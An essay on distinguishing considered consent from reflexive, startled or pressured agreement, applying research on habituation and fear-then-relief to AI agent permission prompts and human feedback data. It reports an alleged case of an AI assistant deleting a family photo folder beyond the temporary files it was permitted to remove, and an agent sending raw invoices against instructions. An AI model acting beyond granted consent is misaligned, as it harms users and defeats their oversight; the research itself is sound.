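# Telling considered consent apart from reflexive or startled responses

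## What makes an answer considered rather than reflexive?

A person can say yes to a question after weighing it, out of habit, or in alarm. Survey researchers, psychologists and philosophers have long tried to tell these cases apart. The problem now also matters to AI developers, because their systems ask people for permission before acting and learn from human judgments about which of two outputs is better.

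When an AI assistant tidying a computer asks "May I delete these files?", a person may click yes because they looked through the list, recognised the files and judged them useless, or because the box was in the way. The log entry is the same in both cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the attributes that its software logs for a permission decision: a timestamp, a running event number, the name of the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The source shows whether a yes came from a configuration setting or from the user, but none of the attributes shows whether the user thought about the request. To work out the response time, an analyst would need to know both when the question appeared and when the user answered, and the timestamp gives only one of these.

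### Kinds of answer and kinds of preference

A considered answer is one a person gives after taking in the question and weighing it, however briefly. Three seconds spent scanning the list and finding only old installers would be enough. A reflexive answer comes from habit, or from the wish to clear the question away, without any weighing. For example, a person who has clicked yes on forty such boxes this week clicks yes on this one while reading an email. A startled answer is one a person gives while surprise, fear or sudden relief is disrupting their thinking. If the box appears beside a warning that the disk is full and unsaved work may be lost, the person may read every word and still be too alarmed to weigh the question.

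Those three terms describe how an answer came about, which is separate from what, if anything, it expresses. A settled preference stays the same across time, wording and layout, like the wish to keep the only copy of one's wedding photographs. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter.

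Psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) is the best-known statement of the idea that people construct their preferences when asked for them. It contrasts three accounts of what happens when someone states a preference. People might report their values as they would report a body temperature, with some error. They might simply know them, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might form them while answering. Slovic thinks the experimental evidence favours the third account, at least for choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. In one experiment he reviews, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. About 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this. They expected people to look for reasons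 when choosing, with the nobler reasons favouring clean air, and to think of what computers cost when setting a price. The third account is hard to extend to every preference, since few people would need to work out whether they want to keep the only copy of their thesis.

The term "non-attitude" goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. One abstract question asked about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. The answers to it fitted a model with two groups almost perfectly, one whose opinions never changed and one that answered at random. Converse concluded that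 large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

A changed answer does not by itself prove that the person had no view. Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions and response categories. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both a lack of real views and vague questions as insufficient explanations. Across 53 surveys, they found that on average 23% of respondents answered an identical two-option question differently the second time, and that better question wording made little difference to the rate. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness inherent in human beings, including those with real preferences.

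Questions about things that do not exist give cleaner examples of non-attitudes. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about an imaginary "public affairs act", roughly a third offered an opinion. The share fell to around one in ten when the interviewer first gave them an explicit chance to say they had none. According to *Fictitious issues revisited*, a later study, even these answers are not pure noise, because respondents work out what the question probably means and answer that. Something similar could easily happen when an AI assistant asks, "May I purge the derived-data cache?" A person who has never heard of a derived-data cache guesses that it means junk and says yes. The boundary between a non-attitude and a constructed preference is blurry here, because the person has a view about junk but none about the cache.

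How a person reaches an answer does not determine whether it expresses a settled preference. Someone who never keeps installers can approve their deletion in under a second, but the preference is still settled because they would approve it again next month in any wording. A patient may spend weeks considering two operations and still construct a preference that a different brochure would have reversed. A reflexive yes can also happen to match what the person has wanted all along. Someone who clicks yes on every box will be consistent across time, wording and layout without having weighed anything, which is a problem for any method that relies on consistency alone.

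### What weighing requires

The philosopher John Rawls drew a similar distinction for moral judgments. He tests a theory of justice against people's judgments about what is just, but some of those judgments are poor evidence. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets aside judgments "made with hesitation, or in which we have little confidence", and those people give when they are "upset or frightened" or stand to gain from the outcome. He calls the rest considered judgments, and they come from a person with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Rawls adds that the criteria resemble those for considered judgments of any kind, which suggests that they could also be applied outside ethics.

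Some of Rawls's conditions carry over well. Excluding people who are upset or frightened is close to excluding startled answers. His earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, also requires a careful inquiry into the facts, which a person who approves a deletion without looking at the list hasn't made. The same paper asks for stability, meaning that competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at different times and places. For permissions and preferences, the useful test is only whether one person's answer holds up, because other people may reasonably answer differently.

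Other criteria do not carry over. Rawls wants judges who have nothing to gain or lose, but the owner of the files has a stake in them, which is the reason for asking the owner at all. It is less clear whether hesitation should count against an answer. Rawls discards moral judgments made with hesitation or low confidence, but a person asked about deleting files may pause to weigh the decision, and can weigh a close question carefully and remain unsure. Under the definition used here, an unsure answer reached this way still counts as considered.

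Weighing doesn't have to involve explicit reasoning. The 1951 *Outline* requires considered judgments to be intuitive, meaning that the judge does not reach them by consciously applying ethical principles. Rawls distinguishes "intuitive" from "impulsive". An intuitive judgment may follow a thorough look at the facts.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction in dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow, effortful kind, popularly known as System 1 and System 2. In a standard example, a psychologist draws one description at random from a pile of 1,000, of which 995 are of men and 5 are of women. It describes Sam, a 25-year-old writer who likes to shop and spends a lot on clothes. Many people answer that Sam is probably a woman, although a man is far more likely. On the traditional account, the stereotyped answer comes from fast thinking, and only people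 who go on to think slowly correct it.

Researchers dispute the sharp division between fast and slow thinking, so reflexive answers can't simply be equated with the fast kind and considered answers with the slow kind. In some experiments, people answer first under time pressure while a second task occupies their attention, then give a final answer at leisure. Many of those whose final answer is right had already given it the first time. When a stereotype conflicts with the numbers in a problem, people who give the stereotyped answer also tend to report less confidence than they do when the two agree, so they seem to register the conflict even without time to work through it. People thinking fast can apparently take in more of a problem than was traditionally thought. The definition of a considered answer therefore includes the words "however briefly" and sets no minimum time.

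### Consent and preference

Consent is an act, such as saying yes, signing or clicking, by which a person permits someone else to do what would otherwise be off limits. It differs from a preference, which is a state of mind in which a person favours one thing over another, whether or not anybody asks. "May I delete these files?" is a request for consent, while "Which of these two replies is better?" is a question about preference. A patient can consent to an operation they dread. A computer owner can want a folder gone without ever having given anyone permission to touch it, and an assistant that deletes it has guessed the preference correctly but acted without consent.

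Consent also covers only what the request describes. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov described asking Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works directly on a user's files, to tidy a family computer. dev.ua quotes him as saying that the assistant "asked for permission to delete temporary office files", which he gave. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the assistant then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, which Davidov later began to recover from an online backup. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the episode as an allegation. If the account is right, Davidov's yes may have been entirely considered, but it authorised only the removal of temporary files, so a longer pause before clicking would not have saved the photographs. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* lists a mandatory permission request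 before permanent deletion among the product's safeguards, but such a request protects the user only if it describes what the software then does.

The way someone asks for consent can shape the preference behind it. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent in medicine. In the model of shared decision-making, the doctor provides information and the patient decides according to the patient's own values. MacLean objects that if patients construct their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor is helping to build the preference that the consent is supposed to express. He thinks doctors should recognise this influence, avoid dominating the patient, and make the process more of a conversation. An assistant that words its own permission requests has the same kind of influence over the person who answers. Whether a reflexive or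 startled yes authorises anything is a separate question, which depends on the conditions for valid consent.

### Comparisons as training data

Preferences matter to AI developers mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model towards outputs that people favour. Annotators, who are paid to compare or rate AI outputs, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones annotators picked tend to score higher than the ones they didn't. The developers then train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. At this stage the reward model replaces the annotators, and it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

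An annotator's pick has the same weakness as the click on the file box. It is recorded the same way whether the annotator read both responses closely or just took the longer one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the method assumes each annotator has a preference between the responses and that the task captures it, and that developers seldom check these assumptions. They grant that the assumptions are plausible when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. The inconsistency they measured among annotators was large enough to overturn some majority verdicts.

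Genuine preferences, on their account, tend to hold over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what people do, and fit with related attitudes. But consistent answers can still rest on a misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable while answering a different question from the one the developers meant, and so will a computer user who wrongly believes that every deleted file goes to the trash folder.

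Someone who has only the answers to go on can use three tests. The first is to time the answer, since a person who responded faster than anyone could read the request is unlikely to have weighed it. The second is to change the wording or layout while keeping the options the same, and see whether the answer changes. The third is to ask the same person again, after enough time or enough other questions that they are not just repeating a remembered answer.

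## How often do people say yes without reading the request?

People often agree to requests they haven't read. The clearest evidence comes from requests that hardly anyone would accept after reading them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, by Sovern, reports that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. One clause in the terms of service had users "agree to immediately assign their first-born child" to the network, and another covered sharing their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

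Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal speed. Most (74%) skipped the privacy policy altogether by pressing a "quick join" button. About 7% of participants turned the terms down but only 2% spotted the clauses, so most of those who refused apparently had some other reason, and a refusal is weak evidence that someone read the terms.

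The result extends beyond students to older adults. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a follow-up in which the same two researchers tested 500 adults aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or an eyeball, and 83% agreed.

Participants in the first experiment saw the policies as a nuisance that kept them from getting to the network, and those who felt overloaded with information read less. People also skip permission prompts of one or two lines, so length can't be the whole explanation. They skip these short prompts largely because they see them repeatedly.

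### Habituation

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition of habituation from earlier research: a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". For example, a person who moves in beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains. In the account the paper adopts, the brain forms a model of a thing when it first encounters it and automatically compares later things with that model. If they match well enough, the person pays less attention and relies on the model, without being aware of any of this. A person can therefore mistake a familiar dialog box with new words in it for one they have already dealt with, because they would have to read the words to notice the change.

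Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this directly in 2013 by having people respond to the same pop-up box many times, then changing a piece of text inside it. Only 14% of people noticed the change at once, according to a review by Vance and colleagues. Everyone had seen the box many times, so the experiment couldn't show how much the repetition mattered. In *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues addressed this by comparing four frequencies of exposure. More frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change straight away to about a third.

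The drop in attention starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over a working week. Each person lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day, looking at warnings and rating how serious they were, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same, while the others kept their content but changed appearance, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red or jiggling. Both brain activity and eye movements showed that attention fell within each session and from day to day. On average, people's eyes rested on a warning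 about nine times on the first day and seven on the fifth, although each warning stayed on screen for the same three seconds. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for the warnings that changed appearance.

Participants in the scanner had nothing to approve or refuse, and they saw 260 images a day, far more than a computer user normally would. The same researchers therefore ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a prompt listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data. The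 students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

At the start, students refused 87% of the risky requests. By the end of the three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same prompt design, but only to 76% among those whose prompts kept changing in appearance. The listed permissions varied from app to app in both groups, so new wording alone did not keep people reading. Refusals fell even though each student saw fewer than five prompts a day.

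Some of the decline could have been sensible learning. The apps were safe, so a student who ignored a prompt suffered no harm and might have concluded that the risk was small. But students in both groups had the same chance to learn this, so such learning can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, which suggests habituation.

Dismissing other boxes can also make people pay less attention to a prompt they have never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a box reported the worker's score and had to be clicked away. Each security warning appeared only once, either after the first picture, before any of these boxes, or after the fifteenth, when the worker had dismissed fourteen of them. Workers who had dismissed the boxes paid less attention to the warning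 and heeded it less often, and the effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the boxes. The researchers ruled out fatigue as the cause by showing some workers a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning and comparing early and late reactions to it.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports the carry-over in two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It argues that the effect can occur even when people consciously tell a warning from an ordinary notification. If so, after years of dismissing update reminders and cookie banners, someone's first answer to an AI assistant may already be reflexive. Making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect.

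### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and many ask for permission as they go. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

The 97% covers only the requests that still reach a person. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts switched off, and about half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance.

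Independent surveys suggest many users know they aren't reading closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that the agent stopped saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

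Many developers who carefully check their agents' code still often approve actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading passwords and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might have both heard of more incidents and approved more requests.

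These are self-reports, and neither group was a representative sample. Even so, close reading seems unlikely to be the norm.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

It is tempting to read Anthropic's 97% as proof that people click without looking. Anthropic says that so high a rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That concession matters a great deal. Suppose that 970 of every 1,000 requests are harmless and 30 are harmful. Three imaginary reviewers would then produce these results:

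| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved (of 970) | Harmful requests approved (of 30) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 970 | 0 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 941 | 29 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 970 | 30 | 100% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every harmful request and the other stops about one in thirty. The third reviewer's rate is only three points higher. A reviewer's approval rate is *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*, where *h* is the share of requests that are harmless, *a* is the share of harmless requests that they approve, and *b* is the share of harmful requests that they approve. When *h* is close to 1, the second term is close to zero, so the rate depends almost entirely on *a*, even though *b* is what shows whether the reviewer stops harmful requests.

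Users reject 39% of plans, which shows they can say no. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting the plan may be a way of asking for a better version. A careful reviewer could therefore reject far more plans than single commands, so the comparison doesn't settle how often people approve commands without reading them.

A rising approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who did 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

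Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, so the fall in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems. Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is better evidence of habituation, because a general improvement in the code should have raised approval over time.

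### Planted requests

Researchers can avoid the base-rate problem by planting a request that a careful person would refuse and seeing whether the participant refuses it. Because the researchers already know the right answer, the test measures *b* directly. In the table, the first reviewer would refuse every planted request, the second 3% of them, and the third none. The clause about first-born children in NameDrop's terms worked the same way.

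Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

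Habituation would produce such a decline. If the test didn't come at a random moment, the decline could also arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Each tester faced only one planted request, so the overall figure is compatible with quite different habits. One tester in seven may have read everything and the rest nothing, or everyone may have read about one prompt in seven. Planting several requests per person would help to separate these possibilities.

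The 13.6% may not carry over directly to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. Approving a dangerous command in a test environment might even be a considered answer, since 82% of the practitioners in a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated setting. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an alternative to manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

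People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Thirty-four of them decided whether to approve each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They allowed 94% of the actions that the task required but only 40% of the others. Someone clicking without reading would have approved both kinds at about the same rate, so these participants must have read at least some of the requests. The descriptions were in plain language, and the session took around eleven minutes, so participants had little time to become habituated.

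Yan's results also varied widely with the planted request. Of the 34 participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but a person could consider it and decide it was a good idea, so approving it doesn't show that the answer was reflexive. A planted request tests whether people are reading only if nearly everyone who read it would refuse.

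A person who refuses every request will pass the test without reading any of them, so researchers also need to know how often the same people approve harmless requests. Someone who does well on both measures may still only scan for alarming words such as "delete" and give no thought to a request that lacks them.

A person who fails the test may still have read the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong. The researchers gave 80 volunteers six harmless and six unsafe requests each. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the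 harmless ones. When the screen also showed the user's original instructions and what the agent had done so far, other volunteers approved between 24% and 33% of the unsafe requests, depending on the layout, and slightly fewer of the harmless ones. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference suggests that many of the wrong approvals happened because the conventional prompt left out this information.

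The same problem is worse with software commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands, not their effects on a person's files. Its example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. A user could read that line carefully, think about it and approve it. If the script were harmful, a planted-request test would record a failure even though the user had considered the request.

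## What do surprise, fear and social pressure do to a yes?

People can agree without weighing a request even the first time they hear it, before any habit has formed. The request may sound so ordinary that they go along with it automatically, or a scare just before it may disrupt their thinking. People may also understand a request, dislike it and agree anyway because refusing would be awkward, so a fully considered yes can still be unwilling.

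### Mindless agreement

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, the best-known study of automatic agreement, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is empty because everyone at a copier has copies to make. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more.

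| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour were following a script of complying whenever the request came with a reason. These people noticed that there was a reason but not what it was. When the favour was large enough to make people listen, an empty reason no longer made them more likely to agree.

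The samples are too small to support much of this. The gap between 60% and 93% is the difference between 9 and 14 people out of 15. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman puts the standard error of that gap at 14 percentage points, so the gap is just over two standard errors from zero. The evidence that the size of the favour matters is weaker still. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

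The researchers' second experiment shows how easily the theory can accommodate a result it did not predict. They posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and to 40 people picked from the Manhattan phone book. Some covering letters had a form the researchers thought was familiar, such as a polite request with a signature. Doctors returned the questionnaire more often when the letter had this form (55% against 32%), but the people from the phone book returned it less often (20% against 37%). Langer and colleagues had expected the form to make no difference to the second group. They suggested afterwards that these people were used to a different kind of letter.

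Attempts to repeat the photocopier result have not gone well. In the three studies in Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), experimenters asked 82, 42 and 96 people at copying machines to let them go first. Fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Both requests combined a favour with a reason, so people must have taken in what the reason was. Two of the studies also included requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced its result, though Folkes had changed some of the wordings, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied, in a passage Gelman quotes, that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." That is surely true, but much weaker than the popular lesson that any reason will do.

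Habituation experiments are therefore better evidence for reflexive agreement than the photocopier study. Langer's idea that people become attentive again when agreeing has a significant downside is still plausible, but it depends on them noticing the downside. Her experimenters stated the number of pages first, whereas in a permission prompt the downside may be hidden in a command. Even when a command was clearly dangerous, most testers in Anthropic's planted-request study approved it.

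### Startled agreement

In detective fiction, one officer often threatens the suspect and leaves, then a second comes in with coffee and the suspect talks. The psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat suspected that sudden relief makes people comply. They tested the idea in four field experiments and one laboratory experiment, reported in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1998).

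In the first experiment described in *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011), researchers blew a police whistle while pedestrians were crossing a street illegally. The pedestrians turned round and saw no police officer. Someone then asked them to spend ten minutes filling in a questionnaire on the spot, on a cold autumn day. They agreed more often than people who had crossed illegally without hearing a whistle or who had been walking along the pavement. In another experiment, drivers who had parked illegally found what looked like a ticket under the windscreen wiper, but it turned out to be an advertisement or an appeal for blood donors. These drivers were considerably more willing to answer a questionnaire about traffic than those who found the paper taped to the car door, where it caused no alarm, or who found nothing.

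The laboratory experiment separated the effects of fear and relief. Some high school students expected mild electric shocks during a learning task. Others expected the same, but after about two minutes an experimenter told them that they would be throwing darts instead. A third group expected darts all along. While they waited, a young woman with no apparent connection to the experiment asked each student to help with a charity event for an orphanage. The relieved students agreed most often, and those still expecting shocks agreed least often.

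So a frightened person does not necessarily say yes. If the result carries over to software, a permission request is riskier just after a scare ends than during it. Suppose an AI assistant reports that a folder of tax records is missing, finds it a moment later, and then asks to reorganise the whole drive. The relieved owner may agree more readily than if the assistant had asked while the folder was still missing, or when nothing had gone wrong. It might be different if the request itself offered a way out of the danger, as when a warning about a full disk comes with an offer to delete files. The experiment didn't test that case, because the students' request had nothing to do with the shocks.

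Dolinski's explanation is that fear starts a programme of action, such as freezing or running away. When the threat vanishes, that programme is useless, and until the person starts another they fall back on old habits, such as agreeing to a small, polite request. To test this, the researchers borrowed Langer's three kinds of request. A collector with a moneybox asked people who had crossed illegally for money, giving no reason, an empty one ("because we have to collect as much money as possible") or a real one about a holiday camp for disabled children. People who had heard no whistle seldom gave unless they heard the real reason. After a false alarm, even the empty reason increased giving, and people hardly ever asked what the money was for.

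If relief works by stopping people from thinking, making them think should cancel it. Dolinski and three colleagues tested this in 2002. A man grabbed shoppers by the shoulder as they left a shopping centre, and they turned round to find that he was blind. He only apologised to some of them. He also asked others how long it was until a certain time, so they had to look at their watches and work it out. A second person then asked for five minutes to fill in a questionnaire. Of those who had received only an apology, 53% agreed, compared with 30% of those who had worked out the time and 30% of shoppers whom nobody had grabbed. The results were similar in a second version, in which the blind man asked "Excuse me, is that you?" and people had to explain that they didn't know him.

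This is good evidence that the effect is fragile, but weaker evidence that thinking removed it, because working out the time takes several seconds and the relief could have worn off by itself meanwhile. The same team's laboratory tests support the idea of impaired thinking more directly. People who had just been relieved of a fear took longer to pick out a face with a different expression from the rest, and solved fewer sums, than people who were still afraid or had never been frightened.

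Confusion can have a similar effect without any fear. Davis and Knowles described a technique called disrupt-then-reframe in 1999. A person selling Christmas cards door to door for a charity said that they cost "300 pennies", paused for two seconds, and added "That's 3 dollars. It's a bargain." About twice as many people bought the cards as when the seller gave the price normally, with or without the line about a bargain. According to Dolinski, the odd price briefly distracts the buyer from questions such as what the seller wants, and leaves them open to a simple argument. The technique depends on that argument, whereas relief from fear increases agreement without one.

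A different team, Kaczmarek and Steffens (2019), questioned whether fear is needed. They modelled two experiments closely on the earlier ones, but replaced the scare with a simple surprise in one and a mentally demanding task in the other. The results were similar to those after a scare, though the two experiments had only 163 participants in total. If the finding holds, a startled yes may be one case of a more common pattern, in which people agree because their attention is occupied.

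People may also say yes to get rid of an uncomfortable uncertainty. Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, measured how strongly 120 students disliked ambiguity. A woman then asked half of them whether they had lost a wallet, and they checked and found they hadn't. She asked everyone to help with a university anniversary. The false alarm made students more likely to agree, but it increased the hours they offered only among those who strongly disliked ambiguity. If this explanation is right, the yes is partly a way to end the uncertainty, which makes it more like a reflexive answer. The wallet question is an imperfect way to test the effect of a scare, though, because the woman seemed to be doing the students a kindness, and some may have wanted to return it.

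Fear-then-relief has more support than the photocopier effect, since studies have found it using whistles, parking tickets, threatened shocks and strangers' hands on shoulders. But much of the evidence comes from Dolinski and his collaborators, and the requests were for coins, questionnaires and a few hours' help. We don't know whether relief would lead someone to sign away a house or approve the deletion of their work.

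### Pressured agreement

The people in the next experiments mostly had time to think and were not startled. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) studied whether people who let the police search them feel free to refuse. They invited students at a university in the northeastern United States to a laboratory, where another student in ordinary clothes asked them to unlock their phone and hand it over. The experimenter said only that the phone had to leave the room briefly, to "check for some things". Half of the participants stored sensitive information such as passwords on their phones, and 78% used them for banking.

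When an experimenter asked 103 students to hand over their phones, 100 of them (97%) complied. Another 100 students met the same experimenter in the same laboratory but only imagined the request. Of these, 28% said they would hand over their phone and 14% said a reasonable person would. In a second study, 90% complied, compared with a forecast of 12%.

The forecasters also misjudged how the request would feel. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant feeling freer to refuse, they expected an average of 4.1, while those who faced the request reported 3.3. Sommers and Bohns think the main cause is social. Refusing implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or the request is improper, and people will give up a good deal to avoid saying that to someone's face. People who only imagine the request don't feel this awkwardness, so they underestimate it.

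Unlike someone who agrees mindlessly or because they are startled, a person who agrees to avoid embarrassment may know that they would rather refuse. When a stranger asks to look through their phone, they can take in the request, dislike it, weigh the intrusion against an embarrassing moment and decide to comply. That meets the definition of a considered answer. It shows that they prefer to avoid the embarrassment, but we can infer little from it about whether they want the stranger to see what is on their phone. Giving them longer to think may not help, because they haven't overlooked anything.

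The experiment doesn't prove that everyone who complied was in this position. In the first study, 56 of the 103 handed over the phone without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked what the search was for. Sommers and Bohns accept that some may have acted mindlessly, following a familiar script for granting favours. Others may have trusted a university laboratory not to harm them, in which case they agreed willingly and the forecasters were wrong about themselves. A result from the second study favours pressure as the explanation. Seventeen students who had just handed over their phones said a reasonable person would have refused, while only five who had refused said a reasonable person would have complied.

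People also underestimate compliance outside the laboratory. During six months in 2006, the Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess the percentage who agreed, offering a dollar to anyone who came within three of the correct figure. The average guess was about 65%. A driver who fears the police has stronger reasons to comply than a student facing another student, so the drivers may have agreed for different reasons than the students did.

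The gap between forecast and behaviour has held up in later studies. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports three further preregistered experiments. When experimenters asked to read the search history on people's phones, 92% agreed, but only 27% of forecasters said they would. The gap appeared again with bag searches, and in a more representative sample whose forecasters could earn money for accuracy. The samples are larger and the methods more careful than in the photocopier study, though the same two researchers ran the replications.

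### Telling people they may refuse

In their second study of phone searches, Sommers and Bohns tested an obvious remedy, which is to tell people that they can say no. The experimenter told half of the participants that they had "the right to refuse" and that they would keep their place in the study and their pay if they did. Compliance was 83% with this notice and 90% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

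The students had understood the notice. Among those who received it, 81% believed they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of the others. Yet the notice did not make those who faced the request feel significantly freer to refuse. Sommers and Bohns conclude that such notices fail because people comply for social reasons, and the notice only gives them information, which doesn't make refusing less awkward.

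Their data leave more room for an effect than this conclusion suggests. Only 105 people faced the request in the second study. Nine refused with the notice and five refused without it. With groups that small, the result is compatible with anything from a slight rise in compliance to a fall of about 20 percentage points. It does show that most people still comply after a clear notice, so the notice doesn't guarantee willing consent.

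Evidence from real searches supports the same conclusion, though it has its own weaknesses. The legal researcher Illya Lichtenberg studied highway stops in Ohio before and after the state began requiring police to tell drivers they were free to go before asking to search the car. Consent rates did not fall, but the notice didn't tell drivers they could refuse a search, and other things may have changed over the same years. In interviews, many drivers said they had expected the police to search the car whatever they answered, and the police did search the cars of some who refused. For those drivers the problem was partly about information after all, because they did not believe what the police had told them.

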